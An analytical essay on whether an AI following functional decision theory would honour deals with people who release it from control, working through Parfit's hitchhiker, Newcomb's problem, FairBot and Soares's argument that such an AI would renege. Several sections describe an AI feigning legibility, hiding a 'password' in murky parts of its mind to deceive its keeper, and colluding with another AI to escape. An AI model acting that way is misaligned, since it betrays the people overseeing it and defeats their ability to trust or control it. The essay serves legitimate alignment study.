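# Whether an AI that follows functional decision theory keeps deals with people who cannot predict it

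## Why being predicted gives an agent a reason to keep its word

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever something computes or accurately represents that function. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presented it as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT), on which an agent should choose the act whose physical effects are best. The two theories agree about most everyday choices but differ when somebody has already acted on a prediction of what the agent will do. Promises often work this way, since people commonly decide whether to help someone by predicting whether she will keep her word afterwards.

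An AI system might one day want something that only people can give it, such as money, access to computers or release from human control, and have nothing to offer in return except a share of what it would gain. Suppose it offers that share to a counterparty, a person or group deciding whether to help. The counterparty helps first, and the AI is supposed to hand over the share later. No court or rival power can force it to do so, and whether it does will not affect any later dealings with this counterparty or anyone else.

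These conditions remove the ordinary reasons for paying. If a court could punish the AI for not paying, or if future partners would shun it, paying would have good effects and an AI following CDT would pay too. We also assume that the AI does not value honesty for its own sake, because an AI that did would keep its promise whatever its decision theory. In the remaining case, the AI already has the whole gain when payment is due and loses part of it by keeping its word.

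An AI's promise is useful only if the counterparty believes it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that the one making it will follow through. This definition doesn't require that the counterparty would have believed something different if the AI were going to break its word, but an FDT agent's decision to keep its word depends on whether that is true.

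### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the standard example, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver a great reward for a ride home, payable on arrival. Parfit is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives a lie away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can see this and leaves him there for the night.

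Parfit argues that he could not get home simply by deciding to keep the promise, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he knows that he never acts against his own interest, and that paying will be against his interest, he cannot decide to pay. On the self-interest theory that Parfit was examining, he should become trustworthy if he can, because that would be better for him. But on the same theory, paying is still irrational when the time comes. Parfit therefore separated the disposition it is rational to acquire from the act it is rational to perform, while FDT brings the two together.

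In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the agent is dying. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, cannot enforce payment, and detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver leaves the agent behind, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

On arrival, an agent following CDT reasons that nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. The only relevant effect of paying is losing $1,000, so she refuses. She foresees this while still in the desert, so when the driver asks whether she will pay, her "yes" is a lie. The driver very probably notices, and she dies. She understands the facts and plans ahead, and she would gladly sign a binding contract to pay, but nobody offers her one.

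On arrival, an agent following FDT asks what her decision procedure should output, given the information that she is safely in the city. The output determines both whether she pays in the city and what she knows in the desert about her own future conduct. The reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* calls this "helpless knowledge", which the traveler cannot keep from showing on her face. If the procedure outputs "refuse", she has most likely been left to die, whereas if it outputs "pay", she has most likely been rescued at a cost of $1,000. She therefore pays, and because she is the sort of agent who pays, she could honestly say in the desert that she would.

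### What the driver's belief depends on

Yudkowsky and Soares denied that this reasoning requires the agent in the city to believe she can alter the past, though it may sound that way. They made the point with a better-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both. Before leaving, a predictor who had been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

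A CDT agent takes both boxes because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both always gets her $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. An FDT agent takes only the opaque box because she compares what to expect from each possible output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is $990,000. If it outputs "two boxes", the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, and her expected payoff is $11,000.

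Subjunctive dependence justifies this calculation. It holds between two systems whose behavior depends on the same function, such as an agent and an accurate model of her. Yudkowsky and Soares explained it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both work properly, though their designs may differ, and both compute 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can infer what the other displays because both compute the same sum, even though no signal passes between them. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's brain and the predictor's model of the agent correspond to the two calculators, so on this view it makes no sense to imagine the agent choosing differently while the model's output stays the same.

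Two things can be correlated even though changing one would not change the other. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but if the Parisian buyer had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The smoking lesion problem is another example. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, so smokers die of cancer far more often than others. Evidential decision theory (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, seems to require an agent who enjoys smoking to give it up, since abstaining is evidence of having no lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion contains no model of the agent and does not respond to how she reasons, so abstaining would not change whether she has it.

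So a predictor and a lesion can produce the same statistics and still call for different choices. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the commitments a CDT agent would make in advance. She would gladly bind herself to taking one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her. But she would refuse to bind herself to not smoking, because she would give up a pleasure without changing her risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares took FDT to be the policy of acting as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act, without any contract.

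Defenders of CDT are not persuaded by this. They can grant that it is better to be the kind of agent who takes one box, or who pays drivers, and still hold that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Some, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may therefore want to bind her later self against doing what will then be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how she decides, and that any agent can get the money by predictably taking one box. This answers the charge that the problem is rigged against a particular style of reasoning. It does not by itself show that an agent who chooses after the prediction should count the prediction among the results of her choice, and the two camps still disagree about that. The dispute matters less than it may seem for the deals considered here, because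 an AI that follows CDT will break them in any case. It is unclear what an FDT agent will do when the prediction is poor.

Yudkowsky and Soares briefly discuss poor predictions, writing that if the predictor's model is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". They again use the example of the calculators. A cosmic ray might strike one and change its display, but seeing 7336 on one is still good evidence about the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper presenting FDT, likewise holds that the predictor's and agent's outputs should vary together when the predictor runs "a decent but imperfect approximation" of the agent. Both papers concede that nobody has a full theory of such dependence, and some critics regard this gap as fatal.

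The example of a calculator hit by a cosmic ray covers only a device that computes the right sum but occasionally makes an error. It doesn't show that any dependence remains when a device computes a different sum that often happens to give the same number.

### Evidence the agent already has

Oddly, the FDT hitchhiker pays because she would have been left to die if she refused, even though she is already in the city and can see that she was rescued. Most people treat what they have observed as settled before they compare their options, and CDT and EDT as usually formulated require the same. Both options then include the rescue, so refusing, worth $1,000,000, beats paying, worth $999,000. EDT agents would therefore refuse, and because this is predicted, they die in the desert too. They would take one box in Newcomb's problem, but once in the city they cannot regard paying as good news about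 a rescue they already know of.

Yudkowsky and Soares showed the same thing with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. When both boxes are full, CDT and EDT agents take both, while an FDT agent takes only the second.

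A CDT agent uses an observation to update her picture of the world, which she then holds fixed, while an FDT agent uses it to determine which question she is answering. When an FDT agent sees a full box, she asks what her procedure should output on the input "full box", and she lets the contents of the box vary with the answer as she works out the consequences. If the answer is "take one", the predictor has probably filled the box, and the expected payoff is about $990,000. If the answer is "take both", the predictor has probably left it empty, and the expected payoff is about $11,000. The hitchhiker's calculation is similar. If the driver is 99% accurate with both honest and dishonest travelers, a traveler who would pay has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, and one who would refuse has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000.

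Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, an agent chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation it might meet. It follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, even if another act now looks better. In the hitchhiker case, the best policy includes paying on reaching the city, so the agent still pays when it arrives. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) named two recent insights in the field: policy selection, and reasoning about what would follow if a computation had a different output. FDT draws on both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality, and Yudkowsky and Soares noted that their preferred version of FDT compares policies instead of single acts.

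Opinions differ on whether the hitchhiker needs the updateless feature in order to pay. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an agent following timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, would pay without it, because she reasons that she would have died in the desert if her algorithm had output "refuse". On either account, she pays only if she gives weight to a hypothetical that contradicts what she can see.

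An AI that has made a deal is in the same position as the hitchhiker at the cash machine. By the time it has to hand over anything, the other party has already helped, and the AI knows this. If it treats that help as settled, it will hand over nothing. It has a reason to keep its word only if it still considers how likely the other party was, before helping, to refuse an AI that was going to break the deal.

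### How much prediction is enough

We can calculate how large that chance must be. Let r1 be the chance that the counterparty deals if the AI's policy is to honor the agreement, and r0 the chance that it deals if the policy is to renege. Let s be the promised share, the fraction of its gains that the AI has agreed to hand over. Assume that the gains are worth 1 in total, that their value is linear (half the gains are worth half as much), and that the AI gets nothing without a deal.

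An AI whose policy is to honor gets a deal with chance r1 and keeps 1 − s of the gains, so it can expect r1(1 − s). An AI whose policy is to renege gets a deal with chance r0 and keeps everything, so it can expect r0. Honoring therefore pays when

r1(1 − s) > r0.

Rearranging gives r1 − r0 > s × r1. The left side is the sensitivity of the counterparty's decision, which is how much the chance of a deal would change if the AI's later choice were different. The right side is the AI's expected loss from keeping the promise, which it bears only when a deal takes place.

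All the decision theories can use this inequality, but they differ in how they set the two chances. A CDT agent who already has the gains sets both to 1, because nothing it does next can change whether the deal happened, and finds that 1 − s is less than 1. An FDT or UDT agent uses the chances as they stood before the counterparty decided, and lets them differ only to the extent that the counterparty's decision depended on the output of the AI's procedure. It cannot infer r0 from the fact that the counterparty helped, because a counterparty who helps an honest AI might or might not have helped a dishonest one.

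Suppose the counterparty has the same chance p of predicting correctly whether the AI will honor the deal or renege, and deals only with AIs it expects to honor. Then r1 is p and r0 is 1 − p. The condition becomes p(1 − s) > 1 − p, which simplifies to p > 1/(2 − s).

| Promised share s | Accuracy p above which honoring pays |
| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | about 0.50025 |
| 0.1 | about 0.526 |
| 0.5 | two thirds |
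| 0.9 | about 0.909 |

In the first row, the hitchhiker gives up $1,000 out of $1,000,000. She should pay if the driver reads faces better than a coin toss by a little more than a fortieth of a percentage point. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the same point without the formula, saying that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces is enough, provided the hitchhiker values the resulting change in her chance of survival at more than $1,000. An AI that has promised half of what it stands to gain should pay only if the other party is a much better judge of its character.

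Newcomb's problem has a similar threshold. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculated that, with the usual sums, an EDT agent should take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. This is slightly higher than the hitchhiker's threshold because an agent can take the $1,000 in the transparent box whether or not the other box is full, whereas a hitchhiker saves $1,000 by refusing to pay only if someone has rescued her. The predictor must be more accurate when the opaque box's prize is smaller relative to the transparent box's. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a simple learning agent with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent knew the predictor's accuracy and could account for its own policy's influence on the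 prediction. Taking one box was the better policy only above an accuracy of 0.55, and the agent switched accordingly.

Some people find thresholds so close to chance hard to believe. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal, who defends CDT and would take both himself when the predictions are merely good, thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do. In the hitchhiker's case, an accuracy of 0.6 means a 60% chance of rescue for those who would pay and 40% for those who would not. Those 20 percentage points are a lot to give up to save $1,000. If the low thresholds still seem wrong, it is probably because we doubt that such a weak predictor's guess depends on the agent's choice at all.

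People are seldom equally good at spotting honesty and dishonesty, so a single accuracy figure leaves out something that matters. For example, two counterparties might both have a sensitivity of 0.05. The trusting one deals with an honest AI with probability r1 = 0.95 and a dishonest one with probability r0 = 0.90. For the wary one, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. The AI does better by keeping its word only if the promised share is below about 5% with the trusting counterparty, or below half with the wary one. The limit depends on the ratio of r0 to r1, so an easily persuaded counterparty gives the AI little reason to pay, even when the counterparty's judgment responds somewhat to the truth.

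Relaxing the two simplifying assumptions changes the required accuracy in opposite directions. An AI that values each further gain less than the last gives up a share more readily, so it requires less accuracy from the counterparty. An AI that would still get something without a deal requires more. If it could get a quarter of the gains that way, a promise of half is worth keeping only when p exceeds three quarters, up from two thirds.

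Neither assumption affects the case where r1 equals r0. The inequality then becomes r1(1 − s) > r1, which is false for any positive share, however high r1 is. A driver who rescues every stranded traveler therefore gives none of them this kind of reason to pay. The same is true of a predictor who relies on something the agent's decision doesn't affect. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who knows that 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes and who predicts from eye color alone. She may nearly always be right, but an FDT agent who knows her method will still take both boxes, because the agent's decision has no effect on its eye color.

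An FDT agent's reason to keep its word comes from the prediction's sensitivity to what the agent will do, and even a highly accurate prediction may lack that sensitivity. Parfit's driver could tell from the traveler's face what the traveler knew he would do. Newcomb's predictor, as Yudkowsky and Soares understood her, had an accurate model. Neal pointed out that a predictor who sorts people into categories, and goes by what most people in each category have done, has no model of any of them. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) distinguishes a prediction that responds to the agent's decision theory from one that rests only on traits such as age, sex and education. A person deciding whether to release an AI may be unable to follow its reasoning and may have only its past behavior to go on. The AI's reason to keep its word then depends on whether that person would have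 been less likely to release it if it had been going to renege, and by enough to outweigh the share it promised.

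## The view that the AI would break the deal

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that an AI following the theory would give nothing to a person who released it on a guess that it would keep the deal. He argued this in 2022 in response to a hope he often heard, that a superintelligent AI with no concern for people might still leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because its decision theory favored cooperation. His usual example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and which would therefore cooperate only when doing so yields more of them.

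He began with a parable in which an entity called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, and tells an FDT agent that he may take either or both. She adds that she has already decided whether to fill the first box. The agent takes both. This astonishes a CDT agent who is watching, because he has heard that FDT agents take only one box. But Omicron, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, never said that she had predicted anything. Her decision didn't depend on the FDT agent's, so he would gain nothing by leaving the second box and would lose $1,000.

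Soares made the same point about the prisoner's dilemma. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a version of the dilemma in which two prisoners each face two years in jail. Either can inform on the other, which takes a year off his own sentence and adds two to the other's. If both stay silent (cooperate), they serve two years each, and if both inform (defect), they serve three. An FDT agent stays silent if the other prisoner's silence depends on his. Soares imagined him playing against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock stays silent whatever he does, so he informs and serves one year instead of two, unless he expects mostly to meet other players who would hold it against him. Soares calls this kind of counterparty a cooperate-rock, and he thinks people who release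 an AI will probably be cooperate-rocks too.

### A keeper who guesses

Suppose a paperclip maximizer is locked in a box and a person holds the key. The AI gets nothing unless she lets it out. Once free, it would be able to take everything within reach of Earth, and it promises her half, so she seems to have something to trade. Soares doubted that anyone would be in this position, because the AI would manipulate the keeper into opening the box, or some bureaucracy would release it on the grounds that a competitor was close behind. He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that nobody can manipulate the keeper and that the choice is hers.

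She examines the AI's code and can't follow all of it. It looks to her roughly like an FDT agent, so she puts the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. A 50% chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of the universe, which is more than she expects from the next AI someone builds, so she opens the box.

Much later, when the AI controls the universe, it considers whether to honor the deal. Following FDT, it asks whether she would have acted differently if it had been going to betray her. It concludes that she would not, because she relied on a general impression that a treacherous AI would also have given her, and 50% was good enough for her. The AI keeps everything and makes twice as many paperclips.

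With a promised share of 0.5, honoring the deal is better for the AI only if r1 is more than twice r0, meaning that its policy of honoring must more than double its chance of release. The keeper releases every AI that gives her this impression, so r1 and r0 are both 1 for these AIs. Her figure of 50% is her confidence in the AI's honesty, which doesn't appear in the inequality.

A modest ability to detect treacherous AIs would not give the AI enough reason to keep the deal. Suppose she adds an examination that honest AIs fail 10% of the time and treacherous ones fail 30% of the time. Then r1 is 0.9 and r0 is 0.7, so an AI that intends to give her half the universe can expect to get 0.45 of it, while one that intends to cheat can expect 0.7. Treacherous AIs would have to fail more than 55% of the time before giving her half became the better choice. With a 30% failure rate, the AI has a reason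 to keep its promise only if it promised her less than about 22%.

The keeper discounts the AI's offer because the AI might not honor it, much as a lender charges a risky borrower more. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* likewise suggests that a generous enough offer can partly make up for low credibility. This is true if the size of the offer doesn't affect whether the AI will honor it. But an AI that reasons as Soares describes needs a larger gap between r1 and r0 to justify handing over a larger share, so a keeper who asks for more to cover her risk makes the AI more likely to break the deal.

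The problem is also worse when the keeper is desperate. If she thinks the next AI would leave people 1% of the universe, she will accept a promise of half from any AI she considers more than 2% likely to keep it. Almost every AI would meet that threshold, whether or not it is honest.

### Telling AIs apart and reading one AI

People seem to have some ability to tell good AIs from bad ones, and Soares agreed. He expected that if people who couldn't be manipulated looked through a range of AI designs, they would approve the aligned ones (those that want what people want) more often than the others. But he denied that this gives any particular unaligned AI a reason to keep the deal.

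For example, suppose a keeper releases only AIs made by a careful developer, and nine in ten of these are honest, compared with one in ten of the rest. Her approval is then good evidence of honesty. But suppose one of the careful developer's AIs is treacherous. Like the predictor who goes by eye color, she releases it because of where it came from, and she would also have released it if it had been going to keep the deal. For this AI, r1 therefore equals r0, however good her record is across AIs in general.

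Soares therefore held one AI's code fixed and asked whether the keeper could tell if that code would make the AI pay or betray her. The question is awkward because the code already determines which the AI will do, and FDT still lacks a full theory of how other things depend on what a given program does. In practice, though, the keeper must base her decision on something that would have looked different if the AI had been going to cheat.

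She also needs to predict a decision that the AI in the box has not yet made. The AI may sincerely intend to pay but be wrong about what it will choose once it is far more capable. The supplement cautiously compares this to promises made at age four, which most adults don't consider binding.

An AI that would honor the deal has a strong incentive to be legible, meaning that the keeper can correctly read its later choice from its workings. Otherwise its honesty doesn't help it get released. But it has an even stronger incentive to seem legible while planning to cheat, because then it gets out and keeps everything. If it has promised half, and being honestly legible would certainly get it released, cheating is better whenever the deception would work more than half the time. So r0 depends both on how perceptive the keeper is and on how much effort the AI puts into raising it.

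Soares described one way an AI could break such a deal. The AI adds a few parts to its mind that the keeper finds murky. She understands most of the rest and decides that things will probably be fine. A more capable reader would see that the murky parts contain a password, and that the AI cooperates only with those who can find it. The AI therefore breaks its deal with the keeper, though it keeps its deals with anyone who can read it properly.

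### A promise that nobody can check

The supplement applies this reasoning to a case where both sides badly want a deal. A laboratory has built an AI and knows that a reckless competitor is two months away from building a second one, which would wipe out both humanity and the first AI. The first AI offers to prevent this in return for its freedom, and promises to devote a large part of the universe to human purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that the AI could bind itself to this promise, but the laboratory couldn't tell whether it had done so, or whether it was lying or mistaken about itself.

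Both sides can lose a lot when nobody can believe such a promise. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models people bargaining over two periods with an AI whose power is growing. After the first period, people can halt its development and keep the terms they have. They do so if they expect worse terms in the second period, even where some division of the later gains would have left both sides better off. The AI could prevent this loss by committing in advance to give people a share. But, as Mohseni notes, any device that enforces the commitment must bind a party that may later be smart enough to get around it. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same worry about safeguards that the AI offers to help build, because an AI clever enough to design robust ones could also make them easy to bypass.

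They compare humanity to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If nine in ten of the cars on the lot work, buying one looks like a good bet. But suppose the seller knows which cars work and can tell whether a customer knows anything about cars. He sells working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. She then can't infer anything about the car he will show her from the proportion of working cars on the lot, or from his satisfied customers if they were all mechanics.

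On this view, an FDT agent is like the seller who is honest only with mechanics. UDT does not obviously change this, although an updateless agent settles on its policy before it learns who the customer is. Keeping deals only with people who can predict the agent wins over the same people as keeping deals with everyone, and the agent gives up less. But the seller has to recognize mechanics. If he often mistook them for ordinary customers, he would lose sales by showing them broken cars, and he might do better by showing working cars to more customers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to make few such mistakes about people.

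### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky and Soares do think some agents could make promises of this kind to each other and keep them. Their evidence is a result about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's source code. The simplest program that cooperates safely does so only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other copy defect.

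In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. When two FairBots meet, each needs a proof about the other, and it seems equally consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect.

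Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The system can prove this conditional from how the two programs work, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and each FairBot finds the proof it needs. The argument works even if the two programs have different code or are written in different programming languages.

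The 2016 paper extended the result to programs with limited computing power, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several other programs that cooperate with copies of themselves. One of them cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone and is another form of the cooperate-rock. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste. They preferred PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. They argued that exploiting a CooperateBot need not be wrong, using the example of a person with a cold. The virus could have mutated and put him in the hospital but didn't, and he does not owe it the favor of infecting his friends.

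A keeper who would release any AI is a CooperateBot, and PrudentBot would betray her. But a keeper who refused to release openly treacherous AIs and released those that hid their treachery might satisfy PrudentBot's second condition. She is more like JustBot, another program in the paper, which cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot can therefore exploit JustBot. Someone who releases an AI because it behaved well toward its testers takes the same risk.

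The ability to read code could even work against people. If other developers are close behind with similar systems, the AI in the box might get a better deal from the next AI than from its keeper. It could, for example, refuse to give her half, and instead let the next AI escape in return for three quarters of what that AI takes. The two AIs might be able to verify this agreement, which would exclude the keeper.

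Barasz and colleagues deny that their results have direct implications for dealings among human beings. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can't use this method with a superintelligence, which seems right, but the AI may still have a reason to keep its word to them. FairBot shows that a proof of the other side's cooperation can be enough, but Parfit's driver had only the traveler's face to go on. A keeper's decision can likewise depend somewhat on what the AI will do, without anything like a proof.

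### A promise of one star

If the AI would keep a large promise only when the keeper's decision was very sensitive to its own, she could ask for less. Soares considered a request for a single star system, which he estimated at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. The AI would break this promise only if it were almost perfectly certain that her decision had not depended on its own.

Soares thought the AI could be certain enough to break the deal. Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that the keeper read it correctly and would have refused a traitor. Assume that otherwise she would have released it whether or not it meant to keep the deal. Then r1 is 1 and r0 is 1 − q, so the AI does better by honoring the deal only if q is greater than s, the share it promised. To justify breaking a promise of half, it needs only to think that she probably didn't read it correctly. For a promise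 of one star system, q must be below 10⁻²⁴. Starting from even odds, that takes about 80 independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds (Soares said about 75).

He argued that a superintelligence could find this much evidence if it devoted about a star's worth of resources to studying how people think. A brain scan or a record of the keeper's actions might show that she had looked in entirely the wrong place or had never noticed the password. In his view, the only reason people doubt that anyone could be so sure of anything is that they never are themselves.

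But evidence adds up this quickly only if the pieces are independent. The scan, the records and the AI's theory of human psychology could all mislead it in the same way, for example if it had misunderstood how people form hunches. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it has made such an error, and a one-in-a-billion chance that the keeper read it correctly if it has. Then q is at least 10⁻¹⁸, which is a million times too high.

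Some remote possibilities cancel out. If the keeper's decision depended on the AI's in some obscure way, that dependence might have made her more likely to release an AI that would break its promise, and only the net effect matters. But people who are trying to detect dishonesty are probably right slightly more often than chance, and for a promise this small, even an extremely small advantage could be enough to favor keeping it.

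Soares also treated sensitivity as something the keeper either had or lacked, but it comes in degrees. He assumed that she had looked in the wrong place, and an AI might well become very sure of a fact like that. But if some faint sign of the AI's intentions had changed the chance of release by one in a trillion, studying her more closely would reveal this influence rather than rule it out. And if the AI used a star's worth of resources to find out whether it had to hand over one star, it would save nothing. It would need to find the answer with far fewer resources, or learn it from research it wanted to do anyway.

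Soares presented his answer as a guess, and it is doubtful when the AI has promised only one star. His case is better for shares that are larger but still small. The AI would need about 40 independent pieces of evidence to justify breaking a promise of a trillionth of its resources, and about 20 for a millionth. The supplement is less tentative. It says a superintelligence would not give up resources "even in small quantities" to keep a promise to people, but it offers no separate argument about tiny shares.

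He conceded that an AI might not care much about its last star. If its real aim were something like protecting its own reward signal, extra resources would soon stop being useful, and a smaller chance that the keeper had read it would be enough to make keeping the deal worthwhile. But the AI would still need a reason to give anything up. In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs people, fears them nor cares about them loses something with every unit of resources it leaves them, so it leaves them nothing even when very little would satisfy them. Some critics accept Soares's conclusion about large shares but still expect an AI to spare people a tiny one for other reasons. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation.

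### Whether people who could check would need a deal

Soares also argued that anyone able to verify such a deal could probably build an aligned AI, and would then not need the deal. This argument applies even if people learn to read AIs well.

The keeper has to verify much more than the AI's willingness to keep the deal. She must check what it thinks it has promised, since its idea of a good future for people might be piles of paperclips in roughly human shape. She must make sure the commitment binds its whole mind and that no hidden part will later overwrite it. She also has to see how large a share it is offering and refuse if the share is too small, or it will have no reason to offer more. Researchers face much the same problems when they try to build an aligned AI. Soares added that it should be harder to establish that an AI will benefit people because of a bargain than that it will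 benefit them unconditionally.

He also thought that people with this ability could get better terms. They could keep the AI stored on a disk unless it wrote the code for a second AI, which they could see would devote 99.9% of the universe to human values and 0.1% to paperclips. If it refused, they could try a different AI.

The best reply is that checking something is often far easier than making it. Most people couldn't find the factors of a very large number, but they could multiply two proposed factors to see whether they were right. An AI that wants its freedom has a reason to reorganize its mind until people can understand it, so that they only have to judge the result. Soares's own proposal relies on this difference, because his keepers recognize a good design that they could not have written. His proposal is also still a bargain, though the AI gets much less and people have to take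 much less on trust. The AI might refuse it, and if all AIs that follow FDT had a policy of refusing such lopsided terms, people could not get around this by trying one AI after another.

This reply assumes that people have a test the AI can't fake, like multiplying proposed factors to check them. Nobody has a comparable test for a mind that is trying to look honest, so the reply shows only that verifying a deal might be easier than building an aligned AI. But Soares's argument also has a gap when the promised share is small. If a keeper would release honest AIs 90% of the time and treacherous ones 89% of the time, her judgment gives an AI reason to honor a promise of a 1% share, though it would not help her build an aligned AI.

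People who can't read an AI at all can still make deals with it for things they can check as soon as they receive them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives the example of an AI that its developer has withdrawn from use. The developer asks it to point out where copies of it secretly sabotaged safety research, and promises to give it resources later. The AI performs first, so it has to trust the developer. The taxonomy presents deals like this, where people can check the evidence immediately, as the most promising. But people can probably verify a promise not to seize power only afterwards, unless they greatly improve their control over the AI.

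## The view that a rough guess is enough to bind it

A keeper usually guesses what an AI will do by asking herself what a very intelligent agent would do once it was free, and the AI later asks itself much the same question. If her reasoning is a crude version of the AI's, her answer may depend on the AI's answer. An FDT agent would then have to treat her decision to release it as one of the things its choice determines.

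Yudkowsky argued along these lines in 2009, in a dispute with Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory that year. They disagreed about a game of Dai's in which the smartest players do worst.

### The smart losers game

Dai wondered why people are not all much more intelligent than they are, given how widely intelligence varies. Bigger brains use more energy and make births harder, but he suspected another drawback, that other people might refuse to cooperate with anyone they knew to be smart.

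In his game, a large number of players are paired at random in each round, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once. The rounds never end. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 10. Everyone learns the results of each round. Players at first regard each other as good, but if someone defects against a good player, they regard that person as bad from then on. They cooperate with good players and defect against bad ones.

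Cooperation can survive even if half the results stay secret and there are so many players that nobody expects to meet the same opponent twice. A player who defects against a good player gains 1 immediately but has a 50% chance of losing 2 in every later round. On average, defecting leaves a player worse off if they value a payoff in the next round at more than half of the same payoff now.

Now suppose a pseudorandom generator chooses the secret rounds. Its output looks random but follows a rule that a few smart players can work out. Everyone knows who these players are. When a smart player knows a round is secret, she gains 1 by defecting and loses nothing, so Dai concluded that she should defect in secret rounds and cooperate in public ones.

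An ordinary player who meets a smart one doesn't know which kind of round it is. If he cooperates, he gets 2 half the time and loses 10 the other half. If he defects, he averages 1.5, though in a public round he also ruins his reputation. Defecting is still better for him if he values the next round at less than about 85% of the present one. Ordinary players may therefore treat every smart player as bad from the start, and the smart players will then defect against them too. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

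| Who is playing | If ordinary players trust smart ones | If ordinary players shun smart ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary player against ordinary player | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary player against smart player | −4 | 0 |
| Smart player against ordinary player | 2.5 | 0 |
| Smart player against smart player | 1 | 1 |

If smart players are rare, they nearly always face ordinary ones, so when ordinary players shun them, they get almost nothing while everyone else gets about 2. For some parameter values, trusting smart players is also stable, meaning that no ordinary player gains by being the only one to stop. But even then, the ordinary players would all gain if they stopped together.

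A smart player in a private round is in much the same position as an AI whose keeper has already released it. Nobody can punish her for defecting and her reputation won't suffer, so she has a reason to cooperate only if the other player's trust depended on whether she would cooperate.

### The guess as a small computation

Yudkowsky told Dai to retract the article describing the game. He thought smart players would cooperate even in private if they followed timeless decision theory (TDT), his forerunner of FDT. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summed up the theory as choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. So a smart player should consider what follows from each possible output of reasoning like hers. If the output is "defect in private", ordinary players will foresee it, even though they can't tell which rounds are private, and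 will shun her, leaving her with nothing. If the output is "cooperate", they will foresee that too, and she will get 2 a round.

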